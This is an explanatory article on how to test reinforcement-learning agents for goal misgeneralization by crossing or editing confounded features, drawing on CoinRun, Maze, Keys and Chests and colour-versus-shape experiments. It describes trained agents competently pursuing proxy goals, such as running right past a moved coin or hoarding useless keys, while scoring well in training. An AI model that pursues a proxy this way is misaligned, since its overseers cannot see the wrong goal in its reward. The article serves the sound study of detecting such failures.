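# Factorial and counterfactual manipulation of features in reinforcement-learning test environments

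## Why features that went together in training must be separated in tests

Factorial and counterfactual manipulation are two ways to find out what a trained agent is pursuing in a game or simulated task. The tester takes features that always occurred together in training, such as an object's colour and its position, separates them in new situations, and watches where the agent goes. Both methods are common in ordinary experimental design. They matter in reinforcement learning because an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still score very well in training, so the problem can't be detected from the score.

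### Agents, levels and seeds

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop: the program, or *agent*, chooses an action, and its environment returns an *observation*, on which the agent bases its next action. The rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action is its *policy*. In the games that follow, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The designer supplies a *reward*, a number attached to what happens at each step. Training looks for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an *episode* (one run of the game from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

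$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The best policy in a maze with a single reward therefore takes a shortest path.

A simulator stores the coordinates of the walls, the player, the enemies and every other object. These internal variables make up the *latent state*. The agent usually gets only a small image drawn from them. In Procgen, the suite of 16 arcade-like games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, it is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

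Procgen's games use a generator, rather than a fixed set of hand-made stages, to lay out the terrain, pick the graphics and position the objects. Each result is a *level*, meaning one generated instance of a game or task, such as a single maze. The *level seed* is the number from which the generator builds a level, so the same seed always gives the same level. The *training seed* fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the initial network weights, so changing it produces a new agent, which may behave differently, rather than putting the same agent in a new level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated one training procedure, changing only the training seed, and got agents that preferred different objects.

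### A coin that is always at the right end

In CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin is always next to a wall at the right end of the level, and touching the coin ends the episode.

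One policy for this game could steer towards the coin wherever it is, while another could run to the right and ignore the coin. On any training level, both can follow the same route, touch the coin at the same step and collect the same discounted reward. Training changes the weights in response to reward, so it does not favour the first policy over the second when their rewards are identical. Adding more levels does not help if the generator always puts the coin in the same place. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and their agent still generally ran past the coin once they moved it.

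The coin's appearance and its place at the right end are *confounded features*, meaning that they varied together in training (here, they always occurred together). The tester therefore cannot tell from training reward which one the agent follows. "Reach the coin" and "go right" are *candidate goals*, descriptions of what the agent may be pursuing that fit its behaviour in training. There are usually more candidate goals than the tester first thinks of. Langosco and colleagues noted that "go to the tall wall" would also explain what their agent did, and they ran a separate experiment to rule it out.

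A candidate goal describes an agent's behaviour and implies nothing about its inner life. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if that behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Under their definition, the model need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

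*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general terms. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. Suppose that a training method may return any agent that is optimal on those distributions, and that somewhere outside them pursuing the second goal leads to very poor results by the standard of the intended one. A lemma in the paper proves that the method may then return an agent that pursues the second goal there. The lemma does not establish how likely this is. Which goal a real agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm (their tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others) and partly on chance. The practical way to find out is to test the agent in situations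 where the two goals require different behaviour.

### Wrong goal or lost competence

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. If the agent loses its competence instead, Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure.

Shah and colleagues show both goal misgeneralization and loss of capability in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. In training, the agent learns to follow a partner bot that visits the spheres in the correct order, so "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" are confounded. When the experimenters substituted a partner that takes the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal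 misgeneralization: it still crossed the terrain skilfully, but it followed the new partner and accumulated negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's image upside down, it lost capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. Ranking these results by reward alone would be misleading, because an agent that does nothing scores around zero, well above one that competently collects penalties.

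A low score on a test level does not show how the agent failed. If an agent earns nothing after the tester moves the coin, it may have jumped over the coin and run to the end, or it may have died on the way. To distinguish these failures, the tester needs a measure of competence that does not depend on the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a recorded path came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. They tried it on scripted paths in a small grid. Paths that headed efficiently to the place where the goal used to be were rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as paths that reached the true goal. Paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route got 0.07. The paths were designed to be clear-cut cases, and Langosco and colleagues concede that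 the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used measures that take much less computation. They measured competence by the average length of an episode, and separately recorded the share of episodes in which the agent took one object before the other.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also capable of achieving the *intended* goal in the new environment. If a tester puts the coin on a ledge that requires a jump the agent never learned, the tester can't infer anything about the agent's goal when it leaves the coin alone.

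### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the intended goal, called the true goal, from an unintended rival, called the proxy goal. A level fails to separate the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

In symbols, let θ be a level, π a policy and Π the set of all policies. Let R be the true goal and R̃ the proxy, each written as a reward function, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy π can expect in level θ when R supplies the rewards. The level θ is *non-distinguishing* if

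$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

The left side is the set of best policies for the proxy, and the right side is the set of best policies for the true goal. The relation runs only one way, so some policies may be best for the true goal but do badly on the proxy. The important question is whether maximizing the proxy can lose true reward.

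Conversely, a level is *C-distinguishing*, for a margin C of zero or more, if at least one proxy-optimal policy earns a true return more than C below the best achievable. Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level is 100 steps from the start and off the quickest route to the right end. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, fetching the coin is worth about 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.05. A policy that runs straight to the right end gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 9.05. When C is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

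Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze that is rewarded for reaching cheese, where the proxy is "go to the top-left corner". A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner and usually distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy gets zero reward and so all policies are equally optimal for the true goal.

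A subtler problem arises when the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. Since taking the cheese ends the episode, no policy can reach the corner, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore meets the formal definition of distinguishing, but a mouse that simply heads for the corner would run into the cheese and look as if it had wanted it. The definition was written to identify levels where training *could* penalise the proxy. A tester also needs the two candidate goals to call for visibly different behaviour, and from here on *distinguishing level* will mean a level where they do.

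If every level in a test is non-distinguishing, an agent that is optimal for the proxy on each level is, by definition, also optimal for the true goal and gets the highest possible score. The test cannot be used to distinguish this agent from one with the intended goal, however many levels it includes and however new they are. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of a Procgen game and testing on unseen ones, which is a good way to check whether an agent has memorised layouts. But if the coin is also at the right end in the unseen levels, the results don't show whether the agent has learned the intended goal.

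Including a few distinguishing levels among many others also helps little if the tester reports only an average, so distinguishing levels need their own score. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose at most the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. Twenty such levels in a test of 1,000 lower its average return by at most 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training, where a proxy-seeking policy is approximately optimal if the share of distinguishing levels is small enough, and their experiments produced agents with such policies.

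### Crossing features and editing levels

There are two tools for making these levels. The first is to *cross* the features, which means putting them together in all or many of the possible combinations. Each feature that the tester varies on purpose is a *factor*, and the values it can take are its *settings*. Textbooks on experimental design call these values "levels", but in this field a level is already a maze or a stage of a game, so "level" here always means the game instance. A *test condition* is a combination of settings, one for each factor.

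Suppose a tester of the coin game can move the coin and the end wall, and makes the wall passable. Two factors with two settings each give four test conditions. The last three columns of the table show where the agent would go under each candidate goal.

| Coin | Wall | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the wall" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right end | right end | right end | right end | right end |
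| middle | right end | middle | right end | right end |
| right end | middle | right end | middle | right end |
| middle | middle | middle | middle | right end |

In the first row, the training arrangement, all three goals lead to the same place. Moving only the coin separates "reach the coin" from the other two goals, and the third row separates "reach the wall" from "go right". The fourth row is redundant for distinguishing these three goals, but an agent might have learned to stop for a coin only when the coin is beside a wall, and otherwise to run right. In the first three rows that agent ends up at the right end, as an agent that had learned "go right" would. In the fourth it stops in the middle, so its behavior across the four rows fits none of the three goals. Crossing the features can reveal such joint effects, which changing one feature at a time from the training arrangement would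 miss.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, crossed four colours with six shapes to get 24 objects, then placed every possible pair of objects in mazes, which made 276 kinds of test environment. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on each pair and recorded which object it reached first. Among the 12 agents trained on a single goal object, shape tended to influence the choice more than colour did.

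The second tool is the *counterfactual edit*, in which a tester changes one variable in a level and keeps the rest. It shows what the agent would have done in the same level had the coin been somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with their mouse, holding the walls and starting position fixed and varying only the position of the cheese. This gave them 122 versions of one maze and a map of the cheese positions at which the agent still collected its reward. In 122 newly generated mazes, the walls, start and cheese would all have changed at once, and any of them might have caused a given failure. A tester can also combine the two tools by editing a single level to produce all four conditions of the table.

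Many environments do not give users the access they need to make edits of this kind. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that users of standard Procgen can request a level only by its seed. They therefore cannot ask for the same level with the coin moved. *C-Procgen* (2023) describes level generation as a black box to users. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts such generators with "controllable" environments, whose parameters the user can set directly. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game itself to move the coin.

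## How the Procgen test levels were built

Langosco and colleagues made their tests by altering the Procgen games CoinRun, Maze and Heist. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first described the experiments, and the 2022 paper revised and extended that account. As far as the team knew, nobody had demonstrated this kind of failure empirically before. The agents were small networks trained from scratch on simple games, so the experiments are more useful today as examples of how to build tests than as evidence about current agents.

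Koch and colleagues note that such a demonstration needs both confounded features and training levels varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of moves. Procgen's generators already provided the variety. To confound the features in training and separate them in the test, the team used separate training and test generators for each game, which differed in where an object was placed or in how many objects there were.

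Most of the training set-up was the same for all three games. Unless the paper states otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level, and a run took about 30 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Training used proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The network has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation. The network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so the agent's choice depends only on the current screen.

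### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the generator in the Procgen version varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates, and obstacles such as saws, pacing enemies and chasms, but it always puts the coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues could therefore train on the ordinary game. For the test, they changed the generator to put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level.

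Moving the coin also changes the route to it. A coin in the middle of a level is closer to the start and has fewer enemies and chasms in front of it. This makes the result more convincing, since an agent that had learned to pursue the coin would usually have had an easier task than in training. A coin on a high platform is an exception, because it is reachable but may require a jump that the agent never needed to get a coin in training.

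The danger also depends on which goal the agent pursues. Touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along never reaches the second half of the level, while an agent that ignores the coin has to survive the whole level. If the second agent runs past the coin and then falls into a chasm, a tester who counts every death as lost competence will miss that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

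The coin's surroundings change too. Away from the end wall, it might be beside a saw or in front of differently coloured ground, and the agent may have failed to recognise it there. Some evidence on this comes from *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021) about the same experiments. They broke down the network's internal activity into features, using interpretability tools that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had developed for an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. On ordinary levels, one feature seemed to detect coins. On the altered levels, coins showed up in several features, mixed with saws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco concluded that the network's detection of coins depends on context, though they called the results somewhat inconclusive.

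Hilton replied that they had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each one mattered. A coin feature could have been left out because its influence was weaker on those levels. The behavioural finding, that the agent does not steer towards a moved coin, holds either way. It remains unclear whether the network detects the coin but the policy does not use it, or whether the network barely detects a coin that is away from the wall.

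jbkjr and Langosco also tried the agent that Hilton's team had published, and it ignored the moved coin as well. This looks like an independent replication, but Hilton pointed out that there are two versions of CoinRun. The published agent had trained on the original one, and the altered levels were based on Procgen's. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the earlier version painted the player's velocity onto the image and the Procgen version does not. The published agent therefore faced a different display as well as a moved coin. It still ran competently to the end, so the new display had not destroyed its skills, but it could have made the coin harder to recognise.

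Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learn to run right because moving right is a simple policy in terms of actions. A result from Cobbe and colleagues fits this explanation. To see what score was trivially achievable, they trained a policy with its observations masked out, and it got about 5 points out of 10 in CoinRun. Since the coin is worth 10, this policy must reach the right end in about half of the levels.

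### Training with some coins out of place

To see how stable the failure was, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. They then tested all the agents on levels where the coin's position was always random, and counted how often an agent failed by dying or getting stuck and how often it failed by reaching the end of the level without the coin.

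A commenter on the forum post noted from the graph that moving just 2 per cent of coins out of place cut the second kind of failure to about a third. The incentive to change behaviour was small, because an agent that always runs right would lose at most 2 per cent of the available reward.

The same commenter noticed that the first kind of failure had become more common, which complicates the comparison. Suppose an agent dies in 10 of 100 episodes and runs past the coin in 60 of the other 90. If deaths rise to 40 and nothing else changes, it will run past the coin in only 40 episodes, and its goal will seem to have improved. Deaths alone are unlikely to explain a fall to a third, since at least two thirds of all episodes would have to end with the agent dead or stuck. But a better measure would be how often the agent misses the coin in episodes where it gets that far.

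Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result but moved the coin differently. They set its horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and dropped it from there until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with the coin at the end typically ignored a coin in the middle and ran on. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

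The phrase "rightmost 20 per cent" understates the change, because the coin was at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length with equal probability, and so was short of the end in two training episodes out of three. Koch and colleagues had moved a few coins to anywhere in the level, while Shah and colleagues moved most of them a short way. Both methods separated the coin from the right end often enough for training to favour the coin.

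The replication makes it much less likely that the original failure was an accident of one training run or algorithm. Shah and colleagues used a different algorithm to train a network with memory on almost 100 million levels. They averaged results over 10 training seeds, with 1,000 test episodes each, and also ran a comparison with an invisible coin to estimate how much reward came from accidental contact. For each seed, they kept the version of the network with the highest average reward during training. When the coin is always at the end, both goals earn the same reward, so this selects for competence without favouring either goal.

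The raw scores of the two studies are hard to compare because the teams had different rules for where a coin could go, and a coin on the ground is easier to hit by accident than one on a high platform.

### An end wall that the agent can run through

Koch and colleagues describe what the CoinRun agent learned in two ways, as "move right" and as reaching the far right end of the level. Moving the coin can't separate these two descriptions, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable for the 2022 paper. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases.

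This is good evidence against the idea that the agent had learned to get to the wall and stay there, but weaker evidence against the idea that it uses the wall to navigate. In training, the episode ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stop there. A policy that heads for the wall whenever it is in view might therefore keep pressing right after reaching it. A wall behind the starting point would be a better test, since an agent could reach it only by going left.

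The other follow-up looked at the critic. jbkjr and Langosco had plotted the critic's estimate over one test episode. It rose much more when the right-hand wall came into view than it did any time the coin appeared, and they thought it plausible, though not certain, that the coin had some effect too. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the estimate. The end wall had a large influence, and the coin, enemies and saws sometimes did. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. One episode and a few maps are thin evidence, and they then compared the critic's value with and without a visible coin over 950 images.

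Removing the coin from view can show whether the critic uses it, but the result applies only to the critic. The agent chooses actions without using the critic's output, so the actor and critic can respond to different things. The critic is trained to predict reward, and in training the coin was a few steps away whenever the end wall was visible. A good critic should therefore raise its estimate when the wall appears, whichever feature the actor follows. So the critic can respond strongly to the wall even if the actor runs straight through it.

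Langosco and colleagues warned that more than one goal could fit the agent's behaviour. The tests support the conclusions that the agent does not seek the coin and that "go right" predicts its path better than "stop at the wall". They don't rule out mixed rules, such as running right until a wall appears and then continuing in the same direction.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a random place. Here the team altered the training game by always putting the cheese in the top right corner. They tested the agent on the original game, where it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

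The original generator is a convenient source of test levels, but the levels are not well controlled. Its mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and in the smallest ones the cheese can't be far from the corner. Cobbe and colleagues found that a policy with masked observations still gets about 4 points out of 10 in Maze, so an agent can earn a good deal of reward without seeing the cheese.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It notes that the mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the path to the top-right corner, the level can't show which of the two the agent is heading for. Otherwise, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They generated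 10,000 mazes with the ordinary generator and discarded nearly half, removing those with no decision square and those whose cheese was in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. This left 5,239 mazes.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how far from the top right corner the cheese could be during training. They trained 15 agents, the first with the cheese always in the corner square, the second with it anywhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues report that the first two agents did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. The agent trained with the 5 by 5 region often did, reaching the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the 5,239 mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner. In other mazes it went to the corner instead, and occasionally it reached neither.

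Enlarging the region where the cheese can appear weakens the confounding between cheese and corner. A mouse that goes straight to the corner square always earns the reward if the cheese is always there, but misses it on many levels if the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 area. Training with the larger area therefore favours a mouse that looks for the cheese, at least within that area. The original finding, that an agent ignores the cheese for the corner, thus holds for strict confounding and only partly for the looser kind. Each region size had a single agent, so small differences between neighbouring sizes might also come from the training seed.

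Moving the cheese changes its distance from the mouse's route, which helps predict whether the mouse will reach it. Mini and colleagues made this prediction for the 5 by 5 agent using three measurements of each maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps between the cheese and the decision square. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was greater.

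The 71.4 per cent figure therefore depends partly on where the generator places the cheese. It would probably have been higher for the same agent if the generator had put the cheese nearer to the decision square. The distances are also strongly correlated, so the effect of each is hard to estimate from randomly generated mazes. Mini and colleagues therefore compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner, but with a longer walk to the cheese in one of them. The longer walk made the policy far less likely to pursue the cheese.

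Koch and colleagues explain the maze result as they do the CoinRun result, by the simplicity of the actions involved. The commenter on the forum post objected that navigating a maze to a corner is much more complicated than always moving right. Simplicity could still be part of the explanation if going to the corner is easier to learn than going to the cheese, but the corner test does not measure this. A separate maze experiment removed position as a cue by placing a yellow gem at random in training, then offering the agent a yellow star and a red gem.

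### Twice as many chests, then twice as many keys

The third game, Keys and Chests, follows a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. Langosco and colleagues made it from Heist, a maze game with keys and locks. The agent adds keys to its inventory by touching them, and uses up one key each time it touches a chest to open it. Only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

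In this game the proxy is a step on the way to the reward, whereas in the other two games it was a place that coincided with the reward. With K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. The table gives this maximum for some illustrative numbers, with the training ratio in the first row and the test ratio in the last.

| Keys | Chests | Chests the agent can open | Keys left over |
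|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In training there is a chest for every key, so the agent is right to collect all the keys. In the test, half of the keys are useless. Koch and colleagues observed that the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. They describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

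Reversing the ratio makes keys more common and chests rarer at the same time, which allows another simple explanation. An agent that always goes to the nearest object would touch mostly chests in training and mostly keys in the test, so it could be mistaken for one that seeks keys. The detours the team saw are evidence against this, because such an agent would not pass a nearby chest to fetch a distant key. Comparing the second and fourth rows of the table would be cleaner, because only the number of keys differs between them. The tester could then compare how many keys the agent collects with how many a nearest-object rule would collect on the same levels.

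The commenter on the forum post suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Such an agent would open as many chests as possible in both training and the test, but would take longer. With the discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of the remaining chests by only about 5 per cent, so training does little to discourage it. If both have time to finish, this agent and an ideal one earn the same total reward, but they can be distinguished by the order in which they take the objects.

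Yet the agent's average reward was much lower in the test than in training, which may be partly a side effect of the edit. The game shows the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. An agent can use its keys quickly when chests are plentiful, but unused keys pile up in the display when there are many keys and few chests. Koch and colleagues saw the agent occasionally try to collect these displayed keys, which it could never reach, and stay there for the rest of the episode with chests still unopened. That behaviour fits an attraction to keys, but it is also a failure to tell the maze from the inventory, and the lost reward reflects both.

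A tester can't simply delete the display, because the network has no memory and needs the display to tell whether it is holding a key. Showing a single key symbol no matter how many keys the agent holds would keep that information and prevent the pile-up, provided that the agents also trained with this display. Without such a control, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent keeps collecting keys after they have stopped being useful. The stronger description by Koch and colleagues, that the agent values collecting keys more than opening chests, would need a test in which the agent has to give up one to get the other.

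## Repeating the colour-against-shape test with over 1,000 agents

A *choice test* is a test level with two objects, each matching a different candidate goal, so the agent must choose which to reach first. Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in a second maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so colour and shape both predicted the reward but position did not. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than by shape.

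The 89 per cent figure excludes episodes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This exclusion is reasonable because Procgen's mazes have no loops, so an agent seeking the gem could not have avoided the line. But an agent seeking the line may also have had to pass through the gem. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding those episodes, and including them would have raised the gem's share.

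### Objects that vanished from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result with the same code and settings, and found that the agent often could not see the objects it was supposed to choose between. Procgen's 512 by 512 pixel image shrinks to 64 by 64 before it reaches the agent, so each square in a 25 by 25 maze is two or three pixels wide. In the 100 randomly selected levels they examined, the line had disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The objects that remained were each one to four coloured pixels.

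They call the original result relatively weak for this reason. A rough calculation suggests, however, that unequal visibility probably doesn't explain the whole preference. Suppose an agent has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. With the gem visible in 80 per cent of levels and the line in 50 per cent, this agent takes the gem in 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2, or 65 per cent, of episodes. An agent that always goes for a visible gem would take it in between 80 and 90 per cent. The observed 89 per cent is much closer to the second agent's rate.

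The shrinking is a bigger problem for the claim that the agent chose colour *over shape*. At one to four pixels, a gem and a diagonal line are hard to tell apart by shape but still differ in colour, so the agent can hardly have rejected the right shape when the image barely showed it.

Training had the same flaw, since the yellow line must have been missing from many training images too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, for finding a goal it could not see. Such a routine would lead it to whichever object came first on the route.

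The red line also had a few yellow pixels in it, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line. These errors probably made the published result harder to get, because the line partly matched the training colour and the gem did not match it exactly.

### A smaller maze and a faster test

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with four changes:

- They drew new lines and gems in the eight colours that come from setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 255. A line and a gem of the same colour now matched exactly.
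- They made every maze 5 by 5 squares, with no padding around it, so that the agent's image showed both shapes clearly.
- They removed dead ends. The agent could then always reach one object without crossing the other, and there was no need to exclude episodes afterwards.
- They made either object end the episode, with a different reward for each, which made it easy to test many agents automatically.

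A training run now took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, mainly because the agents needed far fewer steps to learn the task. The first agent trained on a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original. Because all the changes were made together, there is no way to tell how much each flaw had contributed to the 89 per cent.

The faster runs made it practical to train 1,012 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Agents in the same row of the table differed only in their training seed, which here also determined the levels they trained on.

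| Training goal | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| yellow line | textured | 100 |
| yellow line | black | 100 |
| yellow line | grey | 100 |
| red line | black | 100 |
| red line | grey | 100 |
| white line | black | 512 |

Each agent took each choice test on the same 1,000 unseen levels. An agent that took one object first in 80 per cent of episodes was counted as fully preferring it, because agents sometimes touch the other object by accident. Mean episode length, the measure of competence, was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for an agent moving at random.

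The mean number of steps can be misleading. If an agent reaches an object in 4 steps on 60 per cent of levels and gets stuck until the 500-step limit on the rest, its mean is about 200 and its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that this rarely happened.

### Changing the colour of the line

In the original choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents trained on textured backgrounds stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as competent but had no preference.

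When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. This was surprising because a green line has the same shape as a red one and is no more yellow. If the agents had been weighing colour against shape as people understand them, the swap should have made little difference. With a blue line, some agents lost competence.

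The likely reason is how the agent receives colour. Each pixel reaches the network as three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue *channels*. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears as identical bright lines in the red and green channels and doesn't appear in the blue. An agent can find the goal using either the red or the green channel. Training reward doesn't favour one over the other, so the choice can depend on the training seed.

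The next table shows what three idealized agents would do on a black background, assuming that an agent prefers the object with the training shape when it can see both objects equally well.

| Choice test | Uses only red | Uses only green | Adds red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red line or yellow gem | line | gem | probably gem |
| green line or yellow gem | gem | line | probably gem |
| red line or green line | red line | green line | no preference |

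The agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line on black, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. When the line is green, the same agent sees both objects, goes to the line, and seems to prefer shape. A tester who ran only one of these tests would reach a confident but misleading conclusion. Of the three agents, only the one that adds the two channels responds to yellow in roughly the ordinary sense.

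Shape can still affect which object an agent picks. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright, so an agent that consistently picks the line must be using its shape. But shape affects the choice only among objects the agent can see in its channel.

### Testing the channel explanation

If channels matter, the background should matter too, because it affects how clearly an object stands out in each channel. Procgen's maze textures are not evenly balanced between red, green and blue, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines had produced such different results. They trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds and ran 14 choice tests on them. The results for the red and green lines, each tested against the gem, were now much more alike. The difference also disappeared with grey backgrounds, though many more agents lost competence.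 Since both plain backgrounds had the same effect, there is fairly good evidence that the textures were responsible.

The most direct test had agents choose between a red line and a green line. The lines have the same shape and neither is the training colour, so any preference must come from how the agent responds to the two colour channels. The agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly between the two lines. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

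Agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line did not. The cause is unknown, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may be the colour of the walls, or even of the mouse.

They then checked whether an agent's choice between the two lines predicted its choice in the original test. An agent that relies on green should prefer the green line to the red line, and also the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship.

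The channel explanation doesn't predict a straight line, so an R² of 0.56 fits it better than it may seem to. An agent that adds the two channels has no preference between the red and green lines but probably takes the gem over the red line, so it sits well above a straight line between the red-only and green-only agents. But the red line appears in both tests, so agents that avoided red lines for some unrelated reason would also produce a correlation. Comparing the red-or-green choice with a test that contained no red line would have been a useful check.

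### 512 agents trained on a white line

White has high values in all three colour channels, so an agent can learn to find a white line in more ways than a yellow one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on this goal and gave each one 11 choice tests. Each test produced a preference and a mean episode length, for a total of 22 numbers per agent. They looked for unusual agents by sorting these numbers and by using clustering and outlier-detection tools.

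One test repeated the colour-against-shape comparison in new colours, with a white gem and a yellow line. Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439 (the number is its training seed), strongly preferred the white gem while remaining highly competent. In the original test, most agents had strongly preferred the object with the training colour. The channel explanation can account for the difference. A yellow line is identical to a white one in the red and green channels, so most agents could still see an object of the right shape and enough of the right colour. Whether agents appeared to prefer colour or shape therefore depended on the colours chosen for the test.

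Other agents differed in ways that the usual training score would not reveal:

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent in every test. Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but was much less competent with single-channel colours.
- Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both had a very strong preference for blue lines. When the choice was between red and green, Agent-1278 lost its competence and Agent-410 did not.
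- Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue, and strongly preferred purple lines.
- Agent-9510 became much less competent when the level contained two white lines, even though each was identical to its training goal.

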